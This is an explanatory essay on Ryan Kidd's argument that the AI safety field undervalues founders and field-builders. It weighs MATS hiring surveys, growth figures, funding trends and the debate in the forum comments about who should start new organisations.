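# Ryan Kidd's argument that AI safety undervalues founders

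## Who Ryan Kidd is and what he argued

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. Ryan Kidd co-directs a programme that trains people for this field. On 16 November 2025 he published the essay *AI safety undervalues founders* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates its ideas. Kidd argued that the field gives too little status and support to founders, who start its organisations, and to field-builders, who bring people in and then train, connect or fund them. He wrote that researchers and prolific writers get the credit instead, so talented organisers drift away and the field grows more slowly than it could.

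Writers on LessWrong often open with an "epistemic status", a note on how far to trust what follows. Kidd's reads: "A lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like." He also declared an obvious conflict of interest, because he is a founder and field-builder himself. He wrote "Coauthored with ChatGPT" but didn't mark which parts the chatbot had helped with.

### From quantum physics to MATS

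Kidd trained as a physicist. His MATS staff biography, *Ryan Kidd*, lists a doctorate from the University of Queensland and some independent research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In an interview with Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* (2026), Kidd recalled running his university's effective altruism group for three or four years during his doctorate. He found that research involved less contact with people than he wanted.

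He came to MATS, originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, as a participant. The pilot took five people from an introductory AI safety course and gave them six weeks of part-time reading, then two months for a research project. Kidd travelled to Berkeley and told the organisers what he would change, and they invited him to help run the next round. The original organisers soon moved on, one of them to help start the Center for AI Safety, and Kidd has run MATS with Christian Smith ever since. He is a founder of MATS only in a loose sense, since other people started it and he turned the pilot into an institution, but he did co-found the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for the field. In BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, another podcast interview from early 2026, he described realising that he could do more good by building infrastructure than by publishing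 papers, and in the essay he asks the field to respect that choice.

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the page for the round that ended on 4 December, describes ten weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London, with at least an hour of mentoring a week, help from a research manager and a symposium at the end. MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month and provides another $8,000 a month for computing. Afterwards, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and roughly 80% of recent applicants got one. By August 2026, MATS counted more than 630 researchers who had taken part and had together produced over 215 papers. Announcing its summer 2026 round, MATS estimated that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded a startup in the field.

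Kidd told Haimes that he chose the second round's mentors mostly from people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same office. He came to think this was an arbitrary way to steer a field. MATS now asks about thirty experts to review mentor applicants, and the mentors choose the fellows.

### The kinds of organisation and the kinds of people

yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS report that Kidd co-wrote, sort the organisations doing AI safety research into four kinds. "Scaling labs" such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most powerful models and have safety teams inside them. There are also independent technical organisations, many with fewer than thirty staff, as well as academic labs and governance organisations. Some researchers work alone on grants. Training programmes like MATS fall outside all four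 categories, which cover only research, and they are among the organisations Kidd thinks get the least credit.

The same report divides people into three archetypes. Connectors, such as the influential alignment theorist Paul Christiano, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory and experiment and often set new research agendas. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, are strong experimental researchers who make progress within an existing agenda. Amplifiers have enough technical background to follow the research but are best at managing, communicating and organising. Kidd told Haimes that he sees himself somewhat as an Amplifier, and compared the role to that of a technical program manager at a software company, who has to understand the code without writing much of it. He also objected to the idea that Iterators merely carry out instructions. He said his own doctoral work was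 Iterator work, in which he devised and tested new hypotheses within established theories of quantum matter.

None of these words means "founder". yams and colleagues found that most small labs form around the vision of one Connector, who started the organisation to pursue it. Kidd nonetheless switches between the terms in his essay, and his opening summary groups "would-be founders and amplifiers" together as the people the field drives out. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied in the comments that he doubted the archetypes were real or tracked much that mattered.

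### Four reasons to want more founders

Kidd's first reason in *AI safety undervalues founders* is the multiplier effect. A researcher adds one person's work, while someone who recruits, trains or employs others can add the work of many. He argues that hiring at the margin will not be enough for the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, and that training programmes and founders are "the primary constraints". He cites numbers from MATS showing that applications are rising much faster than what he calls deployed research talent. He infers that founders would close this gap, but he does not estimate how much work a typical founder adds.

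Kidd's next point is about temperament. He thinks that the people most alert to catastrophic risk tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, and that such people rarely charm investors or quickly release a rough first product. A field that selects for worry about AI will therefore select against founders unless it deliberately tries to attract them. This may well be true, but he offers no evidence for it. In the MATS interviews, yams and colleagues report that several people at growing organisations said research vision seems to come at the expense of collaborative skills such as compromise. This is the closest the interviews come to supporting Kidd's claim, but it concerns collaboration rather than appetite for risk.

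The essay relies most on the third reason, incentives. Kidd writes that research roles often bring higher status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, so it makes sense to become a researcher. As evidence he names eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, among them Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He gives no salary figures or survey data on status. In the interview with Haimes he added that a researcher knows how to become fundable (publish a good paper, get a reference from a senior figure), whereas for a founder "it is not at all clear". I would put this explanation ahead of prestige, if only because a funder could check it.

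Commenters gave evidence on both sides. One who leads Redwood Research agreed that status pressures distort people's choices, including his own, and said that MATS has more trouble hiring than it should because working there carries less prestige. Another field-builder knew "quite a few very competent builders" who had left the community. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google DeepMind and mentors for MATS, thought that founding an organisation was already fairly high status, at least once it had gained some momentum. Kidd told Haimes that his operations staff have seen people look disappointed when they say what they do, yet MATS hires only two or three per cent of applicants for those jobs. The stigma has therefore not obviously reduced the supply of applicants.

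Kidd's last reason is timing. In 2025 an unlikely alliance that included Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and child-safety groups helped defeat Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Venture capitalists also backed a series of AI security startups, six of which Kidd names. He wants people who care about catastrophic risk to steer this interest and money before somebody else does, and he believes they can do so only if the field recruits founders fast enough. These events are evidence of an opportunity, but the startups also show that people are becoming founders without any change in the field's culture. One commenter wondered whether founding was still undervalued.

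### Three causes

Kidd first traces the problem to the field's academic roots. AI safety was popularized by effective altruism (a movement to find out how to do the most good) and rationalism (the community around LessWrong, devoted to better reasoning). The founders of both were largely academics and individual technical workers. Kidd says these cultures admire "wizard power", such as doing original research, more than "king power", such as recruiting large numbers of researchers.

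The terms come from John Wentworth's *Orienting Toward Wizard Power* (2025). Wentworth urges readers to seek wizard power and calls most king power fake, comparing it to marching at the head of a parade whose route the leader doesn't choose. But his idea of wizard power includes welding, sewing, writing code and editing bacteria as well as research. He also says that social incentives almost always push people towards king power, including managing more people and growing an organisation, which is nearly the opposite of what Kidd describes. Perhaps Wentworth is describing society at large and Kidd a subculture that has adopted such advice. Even so, Wentworth's complaint that hardly anybody pursues wizard power is weak evidence that a community rewards it.

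The second cause is what Kidd calls biased spotlights. He says that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a popular podcast, interviews researchers far more than founders, and that the founders it does invite almost always do research. He also says its career guide to founding new projects "feels like a stub". Kidd did not count episodes to test his claim about the podcast, and he conceded to Haimes that he might be overgeneralising. Haimes offered a more mundane explanation from his own experience as a host: a researcher with a new paper already has a theme for the episode, while other guests take more planning.

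Finally, Kidd blames funders' wariness of growth. He says grantmakers have held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately. A 2022 memo against "mass movement building" did warn that rapid expansion would dilute the field's quality, but *AI safety undervalues founders* names no organisation that was held back and no grant that was refused. MATS is not an obvious example. Kidd told Haimes that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), liked how MATS chose mentors and gave it more money over time, and that the programme's early growth exceeded his own expectations.

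### Which founders he means

In the comments, Habryka first asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered with a list of sixteen organisations. It includes Redwood, METR and Apollo, and most of the others also do research or test AI models. The main exceptions are BlueDot Impact, Constellation, MATS and Horizon. Together with the eight researcher-founders in the essay, the list made his complaint unclear. If the field's most successful founders are researchers with plenty of standing, it is hard to tell which founders lack it.

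The commenter from Redwood further argued that an AI safety organisation's main product is often research, so its chief executive should spend a lot of time thinking about research. Kidd agreed, but distinguished two claims. The first was that status draws people into research and away from founding, so there are too few founders and the successful ones resemble a "lab PI" (the principal investigator who heads an academic laboratory). The second, which he said the essay had only implied, was that founders in non-research roles do a great deal of good in field-building, advocacy and product development, and that the field systematically undervalues them. When asked, he confirmed that this second group meant people at organisations whose purpose is not research.

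That thesis is narrower and more defensible than the title suggests. It also makes the eight names ambiguous evidence, since they could reflect a field that withholds credit from founders who do no research or, equally well, one in which knowing the research makes an organisation succeed.

### How he described the reception

Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* lists three podcast interviews between 4 January and 1 February 2026. In the last, he told Haimes that the essay had met "a lot of backlash". He said some critics did not want more founders, while others wanted founders who were also amazing researchers and on LessWrong all the time. The first description is unfair to his most prominent critics. Habryka called the essay's arguments "really quite weak" but also wrote in that comment that many more people should found organisations, and Nanda said he was very excited for there to be more good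 founders. The second description is more accurate, although Habryka would also accept a founder who had spent a substantial period under a suitable mentor.

Kidd granted on the podcast that the criticism contained "a lot of valid points" but named none of them. He returned to academic bias and biased spotlights, this time citing the job board and career profiles at 80,000 Hours. He was more specific in his replies under *AI safety undervalues founders*, where he accepted that strong researchers should found research startups and that founders should deeply understand the area they work in. He also thought that the best field-building organisations had come from people with field-building experience, but added that the bar "might be surprisingly low". He did not concede the point about status, and in autumn 2026 his organisation, MATS, opened its first track for founders and field-builders.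 Its stated reason, in *Founding & Field-Building*, is that the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them.

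## Are founders the scarcest talent?

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd calls training programmes and founders "the primary constraints" on growth, but he never wrote that founders are the scarcest talent in AI safety. Even calling them the primary constraints claims more than the evidence supports. Nobody has published figures on how many people try to start AI safety organisations each year, or on how many good projects lack a leader. Most of the published evidence concerns hiring, and it points more clearly to a shortage of experienced people who can work without supervision than to a shortage of founders. Many founders come from that group, so the two shortages are hard to tell apart.

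### What employers want

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues interviewed 31 experts, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each, and promised them anonymity. They then ranked MATS's archetypes by how much each type of employer wanted them. Iterators run experiments, Amplifiers manage and organise, and Connectors set new research agendas.

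| Where the work happens | First need | Second need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at scaling labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Amplifiers rank first only at organisations of 10 to 30 staff. Smaller organisations had little money, and their founders could usually manage the few people they employed. The need for managers became strong at around 20 staff.

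A ranking of needs doesn't show how large each one is. In the comments, one of the report's authors said that many interviewees had asked for about fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author also estimated that each manager makes room for another five to ten researchers, and that each research agenda could probably take on more than a hundred Iterators given enough managers and, to a lesser extent, money. On this account, a shortage of managers can limit growth even where employers want fewer managers than Iterators. Similarly, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team considered managers its most important hire.

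None of this measures the need for founders, because the interviewers mostly asked existing organisations whom they wanted to hire, and an organisation that already has a founder isn't looking for another. One reader compared it to "asking a company how many CEOs they want". An author accepted the point, saying they had "deliberately refrained" from saying much about new organisations because the answer depended on the field's overall strategy. The report still concludes that the field needs Amplifiers both to grow existing labs and to start new organisations, though the interviews only support the need for them at existing labs.

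The bias matters most for Connectors. Most small labs already had the Connector who started them, so they may have little demand for Connectors as employees even if the field greatly needs them as founders. However, yams and colleagues saw many aspiring Connectors applying to MATS and similar programmes, and suspected that the inexperienced ones were not ready to lead. If so, many people would like to start research organisations, but few have the experience to do it.

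MATS Research repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Interviewees complained mainly about a lack of senior people who could supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spend cannot take on many beginners. They hire people who need little supervision and rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard similar complaints from the managers it interviewed for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They struggled to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk.

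A new research organisation needs at least one senior person and will often take that person from an existing team, which complicates the case for more founders. The field gains some jobs, but the existing team loses a supervisor. This is worthwhile if the founder goes on to supervise more people or to pursue neglected work, but not if the new organisation does roughly what the old team did. Field-building organisations avoid part of the problem because their founders need not be senior researchers, which is another reason to prefer the narrower version of Kidd's thesis.

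Teichman's interviews also contain a forecast that favours founders. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments, though employers still preferred Iterators at the time. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd in January 2026 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, also said that demand for Iterators was starting to change as coding agents improved, and described Connectors as people who often start organisations. If cheap AI labour can run the experiments, someone with a good new agenda can achieve more with a small team, which makes starting a team more attractive. But the employers were predicting their own hiring, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly checked.

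### The growth figures

Kidd's numerical evidence is three annual growth rates: 2.2x for mentor applications to MATS, 1.8x for applications from prospective fellows, and only 1.25x for "deployed research talent". He revised these soon after publication. On its first day, *AI safety undervalues founders* listed mentor applications as growing 1.5x a year and applications from prospective fellows as growing faster, so the revision reversed their order. He doesn't explain in either version how he counted deployed researchers or which years he covered.

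He wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. Something that grows by a factor *g* each year grows by *g*⁸ over eight years:

- At the present rate, 1.25⁸ is about 6, so the field would become six times as large.
- Growing tenfold requires a yearly factor of 10^(1/8), or about 1.33.
- Growing a hundredfold requires 100^(1/8), or about 1.78.

The lower target is therefore fairly close. At 25% a year the field would grow tenfold in a little over ten years, and at 33% it would do so in eight. Growing a hundredfold in the same eight years would require 78% annual growth, roughly the rate at which fellow applications are now rising. In a forum comment, Kidd put the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so tenfold growth would bring it to 20,000 to 40,000 people and hundredfold growth to 200,000 to 400,000. His argument that ordinary hiring cannot suffice is much stronger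 for the hundredfold target than for the tenfold one, and he does not say why the field should aim for one or the other.

The gap between applications and deployed researchers does show that some step between applying and getting a job has not kept pace. A shortage of founders would produce this gap, since fewer organisations means fewer jobs, but so would a shortage of mentors, of supervisors at existing organisations, or of money. The gap could also open without any shortage, if programmes became stricter or if most of the extra applicants were weak. Applying takes little effort, and one person can apply to several programmes and try again the next year, so an 80% rise in applications need not mean 80% more talented people.

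The field's growth gives little sign that founders are scarcer than other staff. By rough estimates, the number of technical AI safety organisations grew about 24% a year between 2010 and 2025, and their total staff grew about 21% a year. If founders had been unusually scarce, new recruits would probably have joined existing organisations and made them larger, but the average organisation became slightly smaller. This evidence is weak because the estimates miss many groups and existing organisations may have lacked the managers to grow.

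Habryka made a related objection in the comments. He wrote that anyone who merely wants to enlarge the field can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which "can consume tons of talent", though he thought the consequences of doing so would often be bad. Kidd answered that a great founder would not do more to scale research there than by starting something new. He may be right about the best use of a founder, but Habryka had asked whether the field lacks places for people to work. Teichman's interviews suggest that the large employers have limits too, since internal headcount rules had stopped some of them from growing when they had the capacity.

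The best numerical support for Kidd's argument comes from Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If the field is as large as Kidd estimates, 25% growth would create only 500 to 1,000 new positions. Some fellows complete more than one programme, and some already have jobs or replace people who leave. Even so, the field seems to be training far more junior researchers than it can employ, and new organisations are one way to employ them. Employers respond that they have nobody to supervise junior researchers.

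### Rival bottlenecks

Kidd has named several other bottlenecks. He told Haimes in early 2026 that mentorship was "the main bottleneck in AI safety". In the same interview, he named Amplifiers as the low-hanging fruit of field-building, and he later said that the field now has more programmes for startup founders than for Amplifiers. In the forum comment about the field's size, he listed "strong founders, field-builders, and grantmakers" as the constraints on growth. All of these could be in short supply at once. But calling each of them the main constraint does little to help someone with management experience decide whether to start an organisation, run a research team or join a funder.

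His description of MATS is also hard to reconcile with the claim about mentorship. He told Haimes that 275 mentors had applied for the summer round, and that at least a hundred of those MATS turns away are good enough to teach. He passes their names to other programmes. On those numbers, the shortage is of places in training programmes, as he wrote in the essay. The two claims are more consistent if "mentorship" means the daily supervision of employees, which takes far more of a senior researcher's time than an hour a week with a fellow.

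In January 2026, the 80,000 Hours newsletter *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* described research management as a substantial bottleneck. It said the field also lacked founders, field-builders, communicators and executives, particularly executives who had managed and grown a team of thirty or more. It did not rank these needs. The newsletter draws on a conversation with Kidd, so it does not independently confirm his views, although it says they match what other leaders say. Its inclusion of founders does weaken his complaint that 80,000 Hours neglects them.

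The newsletter explains the lack of research managers much as Kidd explains the lack of founders. People who care about AI safety tend to want to do research themselves, so they pass over managing it, even though a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. If prestige pulls people away from every role except research, raising the status of founders alone could move the shortage to managers and operations staff.

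Zurek's review comes closest to a direct test of Kidd's claim, and it found no "solid evidence" that AI safety has too few founders. Zurek guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, that fewer survive, and that perhaps just a few achieve much. Zurek knows of no incubator that has reported a lack of promising founders. Zurek leans towards thinking the field could use more founders, but considers it equally possible that there are enough potential founders and too little support for them. Zurek is more confident that the field is short of leaders in general, but admits that such a shortage could be hard to detect. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, and outsiders see no sign of a problem.

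Zurek, who had been in the field for only four months, warns that much of the published material comes from Kidd, MATS and staff at Coefficient Giving. Kidd also gave feedback on the draft. Because of these ties, agreement among the sources is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Grantmakers are the remaining candidate for the scarcest talent. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving has struggled to hire more. In May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

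Coefficient Giving's recent practice is also the most direct evidence that founders are scarce. Its staff say the field needs dozens of new projects, such as more specialised outside auditors of AI companies, and that many gaps have attracted no good applications. They now spend more time choosing a gap, recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the project start. So the field's largest funder has money and a list of projects but cannot easily find people to run them. But recruiting a founder takes much more staff time per dollar than assessing an application, so a shortage of grantmakers also limits how many founders the funder can find.

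### Founders who already have other jobs

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argues that many of the founders the field lacks already work in AI safety. Bergal is on the eleven-person team at Coefficient Giving that funds field-building, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She thinks that many marginal hires at large employers (the people whose absence would make the least difference) would do more good by starting a field-building organisation or joining one early. Her examples of such employers include Apollo, Redwood, METR, the think tank RAND, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

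She begins with a simple case in which you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to reducing AI risk. You give up a little of your own work and the field gains almost a whole extra career, so you nearly double your impact. Whether this holds depends on how valuable your own work would have been and on how easily you can change other people's careers.

Bergal has evidence on the second point. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation the team funded among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind.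 The answers also mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022.

The survey is some evidence that field-building changes careers. It does not compare this effect with the research that the field-builders would otherwise have done, and Bergal says she has no rigorous way to make that comparison. The survey also does not show how many researchers could run an organisation. When Bergal put her claim to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, he replied, "I don't know how many of them have that capability." He added that those who do should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people underrate field-building but wanted researchers to spend more time on it alongside their research, which would not require many new founders.

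If Bergal is right, the field has the capable people it needs but has put them in the wrong jobs. That fits Kidd's argument about incentives better than any of the hiring surveys do. It also reduces the worry about taking supervisors from existing teams, because she is talking about marginal hires, not team leaders. It is less clear whether someone an employer would barely miss is likely to make a good founder. Bergal is not neutral here, since her job is to fund the kind of organisation such a founder would start, and MATS is one of her team's biggest grantees.

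### Does money now outrun projects?

The case for founders is stronger when money is plentiful, because each new organisation then competes less with the others for grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder raised its total giving by over 50% and directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including roughly $400 million for AI safety. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants alone in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was on course to direct some $350 million, up from $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025, was on course to direct perhaps another $250 million.

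The main funders together gave AI safety very roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and the 2026 total is based on plans and projections. But if the number of people in the field grows by only a quarter, the money available per person will more than double in a year. A commenter on Bergal's post expected donations from people at Anthropic to add much more, and concluded that the bottleneck would become good projects and people to spend it on. Kidd told Haimes that other funders already struggle to find anything worth funding that Coefficient Giving has not funded.

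Good projects can still lack money. Coefficient Giving sometimes holds back funding from organisations it rates highly, either because the extra spending would fall below its bar or because nobody on its staff has time to assess it. Some money therefore goes unspent because too few people are available to judge projects, and more founders would only add to the number of projects waiting.

The field went through one such period in the summer of 2022. Kidd recalled that there was "capital everywhere" and people launched many field-building projects, and he thinks MATS is one of the few that survived. Many newcomers came to the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few got jobs. Much of the money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, so some projects may have failed simply because their funding disappeared. But newcomers were already struggling to find work that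 summer, while funding was still available and people were still starting projects.

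## Who should found organisations, and what would help them

### What Kidd proposed

*AI safety undervalues founders* proposes mostly inexpensive remedies. Kidd wants the 80,000 Hours podcast and similar podcasts to interview more founders and field-builders, and someone to start a podcast or newsletter solely about founders. He thinks careers advisers should treat founding and field-building as recognised career paths. He wants funders to publish grant calls specifically for new organisations, with examples of projects they want to see. He also suggests that shared offices such as Constellation and LISA hold events for aspiring founders, and that training programmes run networks that introduce them to advisers, donors, investors and fiscal sponsors (charities that lend a new project their legal status).

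He also suggests that someone who wants to start now apply to an incubator that understands AI safety, circulate a one-page pitch, and ask for feedback in the AI Safety Founders Network. He suggests they seek funding from grants open to organisations, or from venture capitalists if the idea has a plausible source of revenue.

Kidd's evidence that such help works is his own experience. He accepts that many great founders succeed without it, but says he would probably have struggled to make the connections MATS needed to grow without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22. Lightcone ran the workshop, and Lightcone's head, Habryka, later became one of Kidd's sharpest critics in the comments.

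Marius Hobbhahn had asked for some of the same things two years earlier, soon after starting Apollo Research. His main argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) was that the field was turning away capable people. He guessed, without a solid method, that it had twice as many capable people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within a month, and up to twenty times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He proposed a standard playbook for founders and a "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000, enough for five people to try working together for six months. A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy replied that readers who tried to start an organisation would not necessarily find it easy to get its funding.

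Hobbhahn was more cautious than Kidd in one respect, since he thought people already employed at a safety organisation should nearly always stay there. But he thought a new team could do without a great research agenda and spend a year replicating and extending other people's work, with its leaders learning as they went. Several of Kidd's critics doubt that this is good enough.

### How much judgement a founder needs

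An ordinary startup finds out fairly quickly if nobody wants its product, but a nonprofit trying to prevent an AI catastrophe gets no such signal and can raise money for years without doing anything useful. Habryka argues that founders in AI safety therefore need their own "strategic map", which they can only get by working on the field's core problems. He wants them to show that they have one by writing in public, or at least to spend a long time under a mentor who has done so. Otherwise, he expects many young founders to end up selling vaguely safety-related products to AI companies.

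The premise looks sound. Coefficient Giving makes the same point in the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for founders. It warns applicants that nonprofits can't use rising revenue as a sign that something is working, and that a company's revenue won't necessarily track the impact its founders care about. A funder trying to attract founders has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

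The writing test is harder to defend. Habryka himself said that a record of writing isn't a great predictor of success, and that he doesn't really know what is. Writing lets strangers check someone's reasoning, but it also favours people who like to write, which was part of Kidd's original complaint. Kidd replied that founders should "workshop their ideas a lot" and that he would welcome more pitches on LessWrong, but he didn't equate this with publishing original research. He does think, though, that founders of research organisations should often be leading papers.

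Habryka and Kidd still disagree about organisations that don't do research. Habryka blames the failings of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy's community-building work and MATS on a lack of research experience or strategic understanding. He says almost nobody on MATS's staff is a great researcher. Kidd replied that Open Philanthropy had employed or worked with several strong researchers, including Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, and that their work had informed its grants. This only partly answers Habryka's complaint, which was about Open Philanthropy's community-building.

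MATS is the better test of whether a founder can rely on other people's research judgement, because Kidd has outside experts review its mentors. One commenter called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had seen, but thought it now mostly supports work on easy, useless problems, and did not accept deference to a committee as an excuse for that. A good manager can evidently build a very well-run programme by relying on experts, but will then repeat the experts' mistakes at scale.

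Neel Nanda is more concerned about experience. He argues that founders constantly have to make difficult decisions without a mentor to defer to, often without learning whether they were right, and that those who get them wrong will probably end up with a mediocre organisation. He therefore recommends spending some time in the field before founding, especially for research organisations, and thinks most attempts to found one in his own specialty, interpretability, are doomed. He considers field-building "a bit less dicey", though it still takes strong connections and a sense of what will work. He has no objection to inexperienced founders who team up with an experienced one. He worries that Kidd's campaign would loudly encourage junior people to found organisations, which already carries a fair amount of status.

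Kidd said that he wasn't mainly addressing junior people. He thinks that founding, like research, is best learned by doing, and that the field discourages some researchers who could become great founders with practice. He reminded Nanda that Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him about being a mentor. Choosing Nanda was a good decision, but he was joining a programme that other people ran, so his success is weak evidence about inexperienced founders.

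Kidd also argued that a healthy startup scene contains many small ventures, most of which will fail. This makes sense for a funder, who can back twenty teams and be content if two succeed, but a founder has only one organisation and may give it several years. A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups*, a similar earlier post, worried that founders naively adopt the risk appetite of funders who hold a whole portfolio.

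Buck Shlegeris doubted that founders and intellectuals are different kinds of people. He compared a chief executive who thinks about research to Elon Musk talking to engineers about rockets, though he admitted wanting to do more novel intellectual work than is best for Redwood. Kidd agreed about research startups, and added that even at large nonprofits such as RAND, the leaders have usually spent some time in research. Shlegeris shared Kidd's view that the field undervalues work that multiplies other people's efforts.

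This leaves Kidd defending founders in advocacy, product development and field-building, where he thinks other skills matter more. One commenter objected that advocates also need to know what they are advocating and why. That seems right, but an advocate can probably learn the main arguments about AI risk much faster than a researcher can learn to run a laboratory. Nanda's advice to get some experience first suits these founders well, but Habryka's standard would exclude many of them.

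### Funders, AI companies and the fifth evaluations company

Another commenter imagined a spectrum of founders. At one end are people who see themselves as founders and want to marshal an army to solve alignment. At the other are researchers who build a team because they see more work that needs doing than they can do themselves. The commenter called this second group "reluctant founders" and trusted them more.

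The reason is again the missing market. Without customers, founders are guided by funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone who wants a large staff needs Coefficient Giving, because no other funder would pay for one, and the commenter considered its worldview closely related to Anthropic's. The companies also largely determine what is prestigious locally, since most of the field's best people already work for them. An ambitious founder will therefore tend to choose projects that the companies or Coefficient Giving already want. The commenter preferred people about 70% of the way towards the research end, and doubted that Kidd's remedies would attract them.

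Kidd liked this comment. He said MATS guards against the problem by picking some mentors for diversity, putting people with divergent views on its selection committee, and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. He expects the problem to lessen as the field grows and becomes more varied. These safeguards are sensible, but they only affect how a programme chooses its research and don't change who funds it.

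The commenter recalled senior staff at Coefficient Giving saying that working at an AI company was often the best thing to do. The funder's more recent position partly answers the commenter. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says many people could have more impact by starting their own projects, and mentions current staff at the leading AI companies in particular. However, it also recruits founders for projects it has chosen, which makes those founders more dependent on its judgement.

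Founders could escape that dependence by selling something. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, runs a fund that invests in safety companies. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that safety must become profitable because philanthropy and regulation alone cannot spread it widely enough. But he concedes that purely commercial solutions are unlikely to address the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. The customers may also be the AI companies themselves. Seldon Labs, which runs an accelerator for AI security startups, lists contracts with xAI and Anthropic among its first batch's achievements. These startups may be doing useful work, but they have replaced one of the sources of capture the commenter named with another, dependence on AI companies.

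Another critic agreed that the field undervalues building things but thought Kidd's five steps would produce the wrong things. The critic argued that founders are most useful on problems everyone else neglects. People usually neglect a problem because they can't see it, so a founder won't discover it by circulating pitches, applying for advertised grants or asking investors what they want. Those steps lead to a fifth company doing evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) or a fourth interpretability lab. In another discussion, L Rudolf L similarly attributed much of METR's success to starting on evaluations when few others were thinking about them.

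Kidd disagreed. He thinks many founders and funders have long lists of things they want someone to build, and that criticism of a pitch can reveal gaps. He also wouldn't mind a fifth evaluations company, because by his count there were only three or four of decent size, too few to examine large, changing models for everything from biological risks to the manipulation of people. He would happily see a second Apollo, METR or MATS, though he might worry about competition in special cases such as token auditors for governments.

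There is good evidence for Kidd's first point. Two weeks after his essay appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, published *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). It lists gaps in the field, including technology to verify international AI treaties, better tracking of AI incidents, and software to detect theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). So at least some neglected problems are visible, and the funder is advertising them. The critic's point still applies to problems that no funder has noticed. Tailwind allows for these by accepting ideas that are not on its list, but its staff must still recognise the good ones.

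### The record so far

If Kidd's estimate of 10% holds for all MATS alumni, around sixty of them have founded an organisation, though there are fewer organisations than that because some alumni will have founded one together. He said he did little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested people to chat. He inferred that founders tend to select themselves once they know the option exists, though he expected most had been interested already. The estimate suggests that encouraging founders takes little effort, and makes it harder to believe that low status keeps most potential founders away.

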